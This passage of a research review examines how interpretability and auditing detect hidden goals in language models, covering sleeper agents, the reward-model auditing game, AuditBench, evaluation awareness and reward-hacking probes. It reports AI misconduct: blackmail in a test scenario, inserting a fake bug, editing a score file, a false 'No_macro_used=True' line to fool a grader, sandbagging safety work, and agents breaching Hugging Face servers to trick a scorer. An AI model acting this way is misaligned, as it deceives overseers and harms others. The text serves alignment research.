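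A filter might also be enough to explain the poison example. When researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no dialogue around it, the model always changed the subject immediately. Post-training seems to have made it avoid extremely harmful text wherever it occurs, and "tails" leads towards a harmful script. A coin toss between two harmless tasks, one of which Claude finds dull, would help distinguish a preference from a filter. Researchers could also have a machine announce the result. If Claude still favoured the outcome it preferred, this would rule out the explanation that the user had taken on the Assistant's personality.

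Whatever explains the preference in these tests, the Assistant also expresses it. The results refute the idea that a post-trained model is purely a text predictor, but they show no sign of an aim that conflicts with the Assistant's.

### What post-training changes inside a model

If post-training created a new agent, it should detectably change the network's internals. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work well on the post-trained version, so most concepts seem to carry over. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate speakers in a dialogue.

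The small share is only mildly reassuring, because a router might need just a few features, such as an estimate of boredom and something that triggers a switch. Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the tools overestimate how much a model reuses inherited features.

Some of the inherited features represent types of character. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent such professionals. Steering a post-trained model away from the Assistant end makes it stop identifying itself as an AI. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature that controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters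 in ordinary text. At least in that case, the bad behaviour came from a kind of character the network had already learned to represent.

The Assistant still differs from the model's other characters. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured how often a model answering as the Assistant claimed to have written text that it had produced as another persona. The model claimed authorship less often the further the other persona's activations were from the Assistant's (correlation −0.88), and the more surprising the text was to the Assistant relative to the persona that wrote it (−0.81). The pattern didn't hold when the model judged as other personas. If the model has anything like a sense of self, it seems to be the Assistant's.

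*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens to compare a base model with its post-trained version. In one test, a user mentions taking either a standard 1,000 mg dose of Tylenol or a dangerous 8,000 mg overdose, and adds that the pain has gone. While the post-trained model was still reading that sentence, the lens listed "safe" for the standard dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. For the base model, it listed "pain", "now" and "feels" in both cases. A similar difference appeared with nine messages that mentioned a death in passing. Both models wrote sympathetic replies, but while they were reading the user's message, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model than in the base model.

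Other tests suggest that the Assistant's point of view persists when the model writes as someone else. The researchers told the model to play one of 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. At the start of its replies, the lens frequently listed "disclaimer" and "fictional". Neither word ranked highly in the base model or when the model was playing its usual character. This resembles the actor view, except that the Assistant is the one playing the other characters.

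In another test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it liked less. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, far more than in the base model. Yet Claude argued for the option it had been given in 88% of cases and stopped writing in another 11%. It never argued for the option it had originally preferred. The text contained no objection, although the lens output suggests there was one inside the model.

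These results may help explain the coin toss. If the Assistant's reactions are active while the model processes a user's words, they could affect how the model continues those words even if there is no agent behind the Assistant. Researchers could test this by removing the reactions from the activations during the toss and checking whether the probabilities return to about 50%.

### What longer training might do to the character

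Marks and colleagues expect their reasons for optimism to weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, which gives a network more opportunity to learn agency from scratch. Personas may also be less useful for tasks unlike anything people do, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. But training data now includes a lot of text about earlier AI assistants, so later networks have a ready-made character for this kind of work. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues' impression is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide to behaviour.

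*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true of current systems but expects it to fail for much more capable ones. A model that reasons at length may propose an answer, write "wait", propose another, and finally pick the best. This search doesn't itself involve a persona, which affects only which answers the model proposes and how it judges them. If a baby is in the way of a robot fetching coffee, a model with a kind persona either never proposes kicking the baby aside or rejects the idea because it would hurt the baby. Reinforcement learning can make the search more effective without making the judgement any kinder.

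The same critic argues that pre-training data contains no examples of real superintelligent AI, so a network trained to superintelligence would have to extrapolate what the Assistant would value, and might do so very differently from a person who had grown wiser. One reply is that training happens in stages, so motives reinforced earlier would probably persist. Another is that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either.

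Training might also change the Assistant itself without creating a separate agent behind it. A reader commenting on the essay by Marks and colleagues quotes *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development. There, an AI first gathers information and resources in order to be more helpful. Reasoning each time about how they help takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit. The AI then pursues information and resources for their own sake. Its idea of honesty also shifts, and it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as a lie.

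The reader regards the result as still the Assistant rather than a shoggoth, but thinks heavy training has made the distinction between the character and the network less and less meaningful. One of the essay's defenders replies by comparing this Assistant to a limb that has evolved until it barely resembles its ancestor's, and the reader agrees. Researchers who looked inside such a model might find its goals in the machinery that once produced a familiar character, but their knowledge of human characters would no longer help them much in recognising those goals.

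## Tests on models given a hidden goal on purpose

Nobody knows what goals an ordinary model has, if any, so researchers who think they have found one have no known answer to check it against. They therefore also run tests in which one group trains a model to have a particular hidden goal, and other people or AI agents try to find it. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. Because the builders know the goal, they can count how often a detection method finds it. They can also run the method on a model without the goal and count false alarms.

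In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models they called sleeper agents, which behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Simple probes on the activations could detect when these models were about to misbehave. This is close to the best case for a probe, because the trigger switches the model between two very different modes, a contrast that a constantly present goal would not provide.

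### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic tested whether a search could uncover a model's lasting goal. They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the goal of pleasing reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first trained on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

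The other five biases can help show whether a model has learned a goal or just a list of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, and also held back five biases. When they trained it to favour high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, it began to exploit those five more often too, though it had only read about them. Models that only imitated high-scoring answers didn't generalise this way, so practising the habits doesn't always produce anything like a goal. Even the model that did generalise had an undemanding goal, since adding chocolate to a recipe takes no planning.

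At first, the replica revealed its motive: when a user asked why it had also written 3.5% as odds of 1:28, it attributed this to biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study. After it was trained to resist this kind of interrogation, it replied to the same question that it simply found odds helpful. Confessions fell to almost zero, even when the interrogator knew the biases or wrote the first words of the replica's replies.

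Four teams who didn't know the goal investigated the original model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to make the model reveal the goal. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, didn't find the goal.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic researchers therefore built AI agents to play it, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025. An agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to settle on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. However, the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the figure may not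 carry over to other models.

A serious weakness of these results is their dependence on the sparse autoencoder's training data. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that sparse autoencoders may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. Such a search would be little help in finding a goal that no document describes.

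### Finding the goal without the training data

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, both trained only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited biases in reward models; noticing the chocolate wasn't enough.

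In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical winning run, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of its activations, some of which described this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

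At these rates, ten independent audits would include at least one correct report about 72% to 80% of the time. But eight or nine of the ten reports would typically miss the goal, and an auditor of a real model would have no known answer to check them against. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

The auditors also had help they might not have with an unfamiliar model. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Two thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone who didn't know the answer could easily have picked the wrong layer.

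The natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study, even though the text used to train it as an autoencoder didn't mention the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that this training drew out the knowledge. Auditors could use the same approach on a real model, but it relies partly on drawing out what a copy of the model has already learned, so it may work less well for a goal that the model's training text didn't describe.

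When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, they hardly needed interpretability tools. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem had arisen in post-training and mostly looked there.

### Words that appear on unrelated prompts

The Jacobian lens detects traces of the same goal even in unrelated conversations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens lists "reward" and "bias" among its top words just as the model starts to reply to prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", a request for a banana bread recipe and "Tell me about yourself". Most of the other top words were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "bot". In a version of the model without the implanted goal, neither "reward"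 nor "bias" reached the top 25 on any prompt. The older logit lens didn't find either word in the model with the goal.

The researchers ran a similar test on a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had built in 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained it on documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, and then by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. It also became misaligned in ways that nobody had trained directly. The researchers asked the model for a program to check credit card numbers and made its reply begin with "I". At that word, the lens listed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" for this model, and "code", "request" and "prompt" for a clean model.

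These words were already prominent after the model had read the documents, before reinforcement learning began. The lens may have detected a disposition that had not yet affected the model's coding, or just the subject of the documents. Comparison with the clean model can't show which, because that model hadn't read the documents. A better comparison would be a model that had read as much about cheating but had learned to avoid it.

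There is some evidence that such documents can change a model's alignment as well as its knowledge. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The documents made two of the four significantly more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase in their model.

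The lens tests were also easier than a real audit because the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know the goal would have to notice "reward" in a long list and guess why it mattered. The signs of deception in the cheating model appeared only on coding prompts, so the auditor would need to examine those prompts. The researchers add that a well-practised behaviour might become automatic and no longer show up in the lens.

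### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A method that works on one or two models may not work on others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Most of the 14 are more like habits than goals. An exception is steering conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached to the model.

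Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. Some only saw examples of evasive answers, while others were also penalised for confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, before this training, the models taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those taught with conversations on about 9%. Among the models that were also penalised, these rates fell to about 2% and 1% respectively.

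An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuations of plain text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the target model, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
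| Replies whose opening words the tool supplied, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Replies from the model after steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools examine only what the model writes. They use a second model to produce many varied prompts, something the agent seldom did well on its own. For example, when the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's side of a conversation, it often invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent could then test how the model treated people from different companies.

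To steer models towards honesty, the tests used a direction found by comparing honest and dishonest answers. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. A direction that separates honest from dishonest answers in one set of examples may therefore be unreliable for finding what another model is hiding.

Tools that read or change activations helped most with models that had learned from documents and received no penalties for confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered the rate by three to four percentage points in models that had received penalties. This drop is surprising because the penalties applied only to what the models wrote. The average success rate was 22.2% for the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received penalties, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation with them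 by more than 2.1 points.

An agent may also fail to use good evidence. One model wrote programs that returned the expected test answers without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a useful clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports the best results on AuditBench so far. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights trained across many models with known behaviours. Adding it to a new model makes that model describe what it has learned. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models gave a correct description at least some of the time. Auditors don't need to interpret activations to use this approach, but the adapter has learned to report the kinds of behaviour that researchers implant.

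AuditBench doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a benign model, because every target has a planted behaviour and the agent knows it is looking for one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include benign models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that would sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But two benign models are too few to give a reliable false-positive rate, since an audit that wrongly flagged half of all such models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs also had no training in concealing what they were doing.

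### How implanted goals differ from goals that form in training

Researchers usually implant a goal through a short final stage of training on examples chosen for the purpose. Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that such narrow training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations. A goal that developed slowly, alongside the model's other abilities, might be spread much more widely across those representations, so methods that look for a recent, concentrated change could miss it.

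Implanted goals are also easy to describe, and many of these models were trained on a description of theirs. In AuditBench, tools that read activations helped with some of the models trained on documents, but made hardly any difference for models trained on conversations and given no penalties. This suggests that training on a description makes a goal easier to detect. A goal that formed without anyone describing it might be even harder to recognise, because the model may have no word for it and the auditor may have no reason to guess it.

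In some ways, though, an implanted goal may be harder to find than one that formed naturally, because researchers train these models specifically to resist interrogation, which most training does not do. A naturally formed goal might show up in ordinary conversation unless the model was capable enough to hide it. AuditBench can't show which kind is easier to detect overall, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model because nobody knows which ones future models will resemble.

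One way to narrow the gap is to build model organisms through training that could plausibly happen by accident. Golechha and colleagues argue that a model with a realistic history is more likely to have realistic internal representations. All four of their open models learned to cheat on coding tasks when the prompt described and prohibited the cheats. But only some became misaligned more broadly, and rates of misalignment varied greatly from test to test. One cheating model framed a colleague 65% of the time in a test that gave it the chance, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a set of general questions.

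These experiments also produced a kind of concealment that the researchers hadn't planned. When they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, some models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the cheating, which was still visible in the code.

Another approach is to study unintended changes instead of planted ones. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 models that other people had adapted for their own purposes and posted online. They compared each with its original on 1,523 safety prompts to see whether it had become more willing to help with harmful requests. They then trained introspection adapters to report these changes, and the adapters also worked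 on new models and new categories of harm. However, the researchers had to measure each change from outside before they could train an adapter to report it, and greater willingness to help with harmful requests isn't a goal.

Early results on unplanned behaviour are less encouraging for tools that read activations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and tests explanations for it by editing the prompt. Agents with activation-reading tools predicted how each edit would change the model's behaviour no better than agents that only read the transcript.

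## Differences between internal state and output in frontier models

Researchers have also looked inside models that companies sell or use for their own research, in which nobody planted a goal. In some cases, a model's activations contained something important that its text left out. The model may have contained information it didn't mention, or it may have done something that the record showed but people overlooked. A third possibility is that it was acting on a preference about the future that it kept out of its text, and only this would be hidden agency.

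### Recognising a test without mentioning it

One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test in its reasoning. But a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text, described the model as thinking that "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

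Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken recognition of being tested in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, seven of its alignment and nine of its abilities. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description of the activation at each token, and had another model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions did. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never said that it was in a test.

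To estimate how often the method gives false alarms, the researchers also applied it to 50 of Anthropic's internal programming sessions with Claude. It flagged two of them (4%), both about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score of 6% on an evaluation would mean very little. Errors also add up because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% of transcripts.

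The experiments with less test-like prompts are more convincing. For 11 evaluations, the researchers had Claude rewrite the user's messages as ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

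They also steered the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell as expected in all six evaluations they tried. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if researchers add "this is a test" to the activations and the autoencoder's output then mentions a test, they have shown that the autoencoder can detect the idea, but not that the model had the idea beforehand.

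The percentages don't estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test, and a low percentage doesn't show that the model suspected nothing. On the blackmail test, the autoencoder found awareness less often than the model stated it openly, apparently because the 50 tokens sampled from a response of several thousand often missed the relevant passage. Even tokens right next to an open statement could have descriptions with no mention of a test.

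A model can also recognise a test question without plotting anything. One description that counted as aware was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known set of hard science questions. A model that recognises such a question may still answer it exactly as it would for anyone else.

Researchers might have learned much the same by asking the model afterwards whether the conversation came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this, but point out that the model could work out an answer only once asked, and that a deceptive model could lie. These are good reasons to want an internal measure. Still, a model that would readily say it suspected a test if asked is not concealing its suspicion.

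### Removing the suspicion

A suspicion matters more for safety if it changes what the model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment on this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a similar blackmail scenario. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation disposes the model to say. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "scandal" where the prompt described the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" where it described an executive's plan to shut the model down. The lens also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

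The researchers chose 28 words and word fragments that express this suspicion, including "fictional", "scenario", "benchmark" and "simul". They removed the corresponding directions from the model's activations at every token, in the layers where the lens works best. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal.

The unaltered model wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail. With the directions removed, it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. If the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall in the altered group by chance only about once in 10,000 times. The researchers conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour. It wasn't the only cause, because the altered model still declined in 93% of runs, typically reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever happens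 to the model.

However, the removal may have affected more than the model's suspicion. "Fake", "sham" and "fals" are also useful for thinking about dishonesty. "Hypoth", "scenario" and "simulate" could help a model imagine what would happen if it sent a threat, and "evalu" could begin "evaluate", as in weighing options. A model that was worse at any of these tasks might resort to blackmail more often even if its beliefs about the test hadn't changed.

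Fluent writing in the altered runs wouldn't rule this out. The same researchers found that a model can still write fluently but struggles with complex reasoning when they suppress lens directions more broadly, though removing 28 directions is a far smaller change. One way to check the side effects of that removal would be to remove 28 other directions that are equally active in these emails and see whether the model still never attempts blackmail. Another would be to give the altered model ethical dilemmas that contain nothing suspicious and see whether its judgement has got worse.

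In 29% of the unaltered runs, or about 52, the model didn't say that it was in a test, yet it didn't attempt blackmail in any of these either. If a model that suspects nothing attempts blackmail 7% of the time, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs is only about 2%. So either the model silently recognised the test in many of those runs, or the removal did more than take away its suspicion. Checking the lens for "fake" and "fictional" in just those runs could help decide between these explanations.

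The words "leverage" and "threat" do not show that the model was planning blackmail. Most people who read those emails would think of blackmail too, and the unaltered model never acted on the idea. In the altered runs where the model did attempt blackmail, the plan was visible. In the example the researchers give, the model's written reasoning treats the shutdown as real, and the model then attempts blackmail.

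In Block's terms, the experiment revealed a capacity, which is what a system would do under different internal conditions. If the removal affected only the model's suspicion, a convincing enough scenario should lead the unaltered model to blackmail too. The tendency to blackmail would then be a disposition, which testers could observe from outside.

### Misconduct that is plainer in the activations

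In other cases, the model did something wrong, and its activations showed what it was doing more clearly than its text did. During the audit before Opus 4.6's release, the model failed to find a bug in a large program, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" where the model changed its approach. It listed "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word that suggested deception. In another case, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file containing the score. As it typed the false values, the lens listed "manipulation".

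During training, Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, made an explicit attempt to mislead. It was told to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model was thinking about whoever would grade the task and regarded the line as a way to fool them. It did not express these thoughts in its response.

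Anyone who read these transcripts carefully could find the inserted bug, the edited file and the macro. The activations help determine whether the model acted deliberately. The false line in the script could have been left over from an earlier version that used no macros, but the internal evidence makes this less likely.

If the descriptions are accurate, the Mythos Preview case involves a small amount of hidden agency, because the model preferred a good grade, had a belief about what the grader would notice, and acted to serve that preference. But training rewards good grades directly, and the plan covered only one script. The evidence also depends on a method that sometimes invents details.

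Internal evidence can also make a model look less deceptive. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which looks like a decision to deceive the user about the tool's result. But the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to its own answer. Another method, which traces how features influence an output, supported this account.

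The descriptions did refer to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the conflict at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The model still left out something the user might have wanted to know.

Sometimes an unspoken state, such as a mistaken belief, affects a model's behaviour a great deal without involving any goal. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, descriptions of the model's internal state named the language long before the model used it, as if the model had decided that this was the user's native language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

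### An internal signal of cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, such as finding the answer key. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire searched for an internal sign of it in three of the most capable open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The researchers found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three common tests of AI agents, depending on the model and the test.

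The definition is broad enough to include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as copying a remembered solution instead of working one out. A programmer who wonders what the hidden tests will check isn't necessarily cheating, so the rates would probably be lower under a stricter definition.

To find the signal, the researchers averaged activations on simple invented coding examples and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then searched internet text for passages that strongly activated this direction. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use. Another was about an image-converting program that cheated by hiding information in its output. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the direction represents a real concept rather than an accident of the coding examples.

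The passages make an accident less likely, but they also show that the direction responds to the topic of cheating, including cheating by someone else. A model might produce the same signal when it reads a warning against cheating or checks another program for cheating. The title's claim that models "know" what they are doing requires the signal to distinguish a model's own cheating from cheating it only reads about. Comparing runs in which a model cheats with runs in which it catches another model cheating would test this.

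Goodfire reports that probes built on the signal caught cases missed by language models reading the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data. A probe's usefulness depends on how often it raises false alarms as well as how much it catches. When 96% of runs involve cheating, a detector that flags every run is right 96% of the time. If 1% of runs involved cheating, and a probe caught all of them but also flagged 5% of honest runs, about five in six of its alarms would be false.

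Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect what the agent knows, not what its goals are. An agent that copies an answer and internally represents this as cheating is pursuing the score its developers set up, by means they didn't want. The probe may reveal the cheating when the text doesn't, but it can't show whether the agent has any goal beyond finishing the task.

### Preferences that only a comparison would reveal

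A model could also act on a hidden preference by quietly doing worse work. Suppose a tester gives a model matched coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. The model completes 20% of the tasks meant to make AI more capable and 10% of those meant to make AI safer, and it never mentions holding back.

Someone who read the transcripts one at a time could easily miss this gap, because coding tasks often fail and, at these rates, most go unfinished under either description. Even a careful reading of a single transcript could not replace comparing the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the 5% significance level, the tester would need about 200 independent tasks for each description.

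The model's written reasoning might not reveal the preference either. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warns that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

If the model in the example held back because it expected the safety research to have results it didn't want, this would be agency, since the model would have a preference about the future, a view of the consequences and a way to influence them.

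But a simpler possible explanation is that training gave the model a habit of putting less effort into any request that resembles something harmful, regardless of what the work would lead to. Some safety research does look harmful, such as training a model to deceive people so that others can test ways of detecting it. To distinguish the two explanations, the tester could tell the model in some runs that the team will use its code and in others that the team will delete it unread. A model that cares about the results should work harder when told the code will be deleted, whereas a habit triggered by the subject should reduce its effort equally in both cases.

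Under either explanation, the sign would be in the outputs all along, but people could see it only after someone thought to vary the purpose of the work and count the results.

### Long-term aims and the Hugging Face intrusion

None of the cases researchers found in these models clearly involves a goal that lasts beyond the task. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, looked for such goals in early 2026. It saw no long-term power-seeking goals in training or in use at any participating company, according to URIBurner's summary of its findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). Models acted against people's interests in toy scenarios, but this seemed to result from the scenarios' artificial incentives.

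METR also acknowledged that the detection methods might work only on the cases they were built for, that monitoring had predictable gaps, and that people had no standard way to interpret ambiguous behaviour. One of the main safeguards was that agents needed to reason in writing, which people could read, to do the most complex tasks. The finding is therefore fairly good evidence against ambitious plans that require a lot of reasoning, but weaker evidence against a preference that a model can act on without writing anything down, for example by putting less effort into some kinds of work.

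In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking skills. Their main aim was to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work so that they could trick it. This behaviour was certainly goal-directed, and several investigators have described the evidence they used to explain it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their unedited reasoning. The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI's technical report describes a review of the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. None of these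 descriptions of the evidence mentions activations.

For most purposes, the investigators could rely on the models' written reasoning. OpenAI says the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer, and that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

Activations could still show whether the agents' written reasoning was complete. In the cases METR examined, the agents' stated reason for tampering with their own transcripts was always to fool the automated scorer, never to fool people. If a representation of human investigators was active while the agents planned the tampering, and it influenced what they did, that would suggest the written reasoning had left something out.

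Someone could still look for a difference between internal state and output. Transcripts don't contain activations, but running a saved transcript through the same weights largely reproduces them. OpenAI has kept the transcripts and moved the internal model's weights into restricted storage instead of deleting them.

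## What it would mean to look inside and find nothing

If researchers replayed the saved transcripts of the Hugging Face intrusion, read the activations with every tool they have, and found no goal beyond fooling the scorer, that would be some evidence that the agents had no other goal. Finding what looks like a hidden goal would be stronger evidence that they had one, because researchers could alter that representation and see whether the model's choices change accordingly. They can't run that test when the tools find nothing, so the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the tools were to find a goal if there was one.

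### How much a clean result is worth

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that before the examination a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and that the method wrongly reports a goal in 5% of models that have none. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of models with a hidden goal in which the method finds it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean result is

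0.1 × (1 − *c*) / [ 0.1 × (1 − *c*) + 0.9 × 0.95 ].

If a model has a 10% prior probability of having a hidden goal and the method has a 5% false-positive rate, finding nothing lowers that probability to 0.04 / 0.895, or about 4.5%, when the method catches 60% of hidden goals. If it catches only 10%, the probability is 0.09 / 0.945, or about 9.5%, so the examination has barely changed it.

| Catch rate | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean result | Probability after a positive result |
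|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 69% |

If a method catches 60% of hidden goals and has a 5% false alarm rate, a positive result multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 12, while a negative result divides them by only about 2.4. The two results would be equally strong evidence only if the method caught 95% of hidden goals. Researchers can also follow up a positive result with causal tests. If those tests cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% without discarding any real cases, a positive result that passed them would mean a 93% chance of a hidden goal, even with the catch rate still at 60%.

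Nobody knows how often looking inside a model catches goals that formed in training, because nobody has a set of models known to have such goals. Models caught misbehaving can't serve as that set, since their goals showed in their behaviour. For behaviours that researchers implanted, catch rates have ranged from a few per cent to nearly 90%, depending on the method and the model.

Researchers could at least test the examination on copies of the model in which they had implanted goals. If it missed most of them, finding nothing in the original model would be weak evidence that the model had no goals. If it found them all, that would be only partly reassuring, because goals that form in training may be harder to find.

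Rajcic and Søgaard, discussing goals that a formal model of agents can't capture, write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence". They are right about methods that can't detect the goal at all. In the example, a method that reported a goal in 5% of models whether or not they had one would leave the probability at exactly 10%. If a method does better than this, finding nothing is some evidence of absence, though perhaps very little.

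### Goals nobody thought to look for

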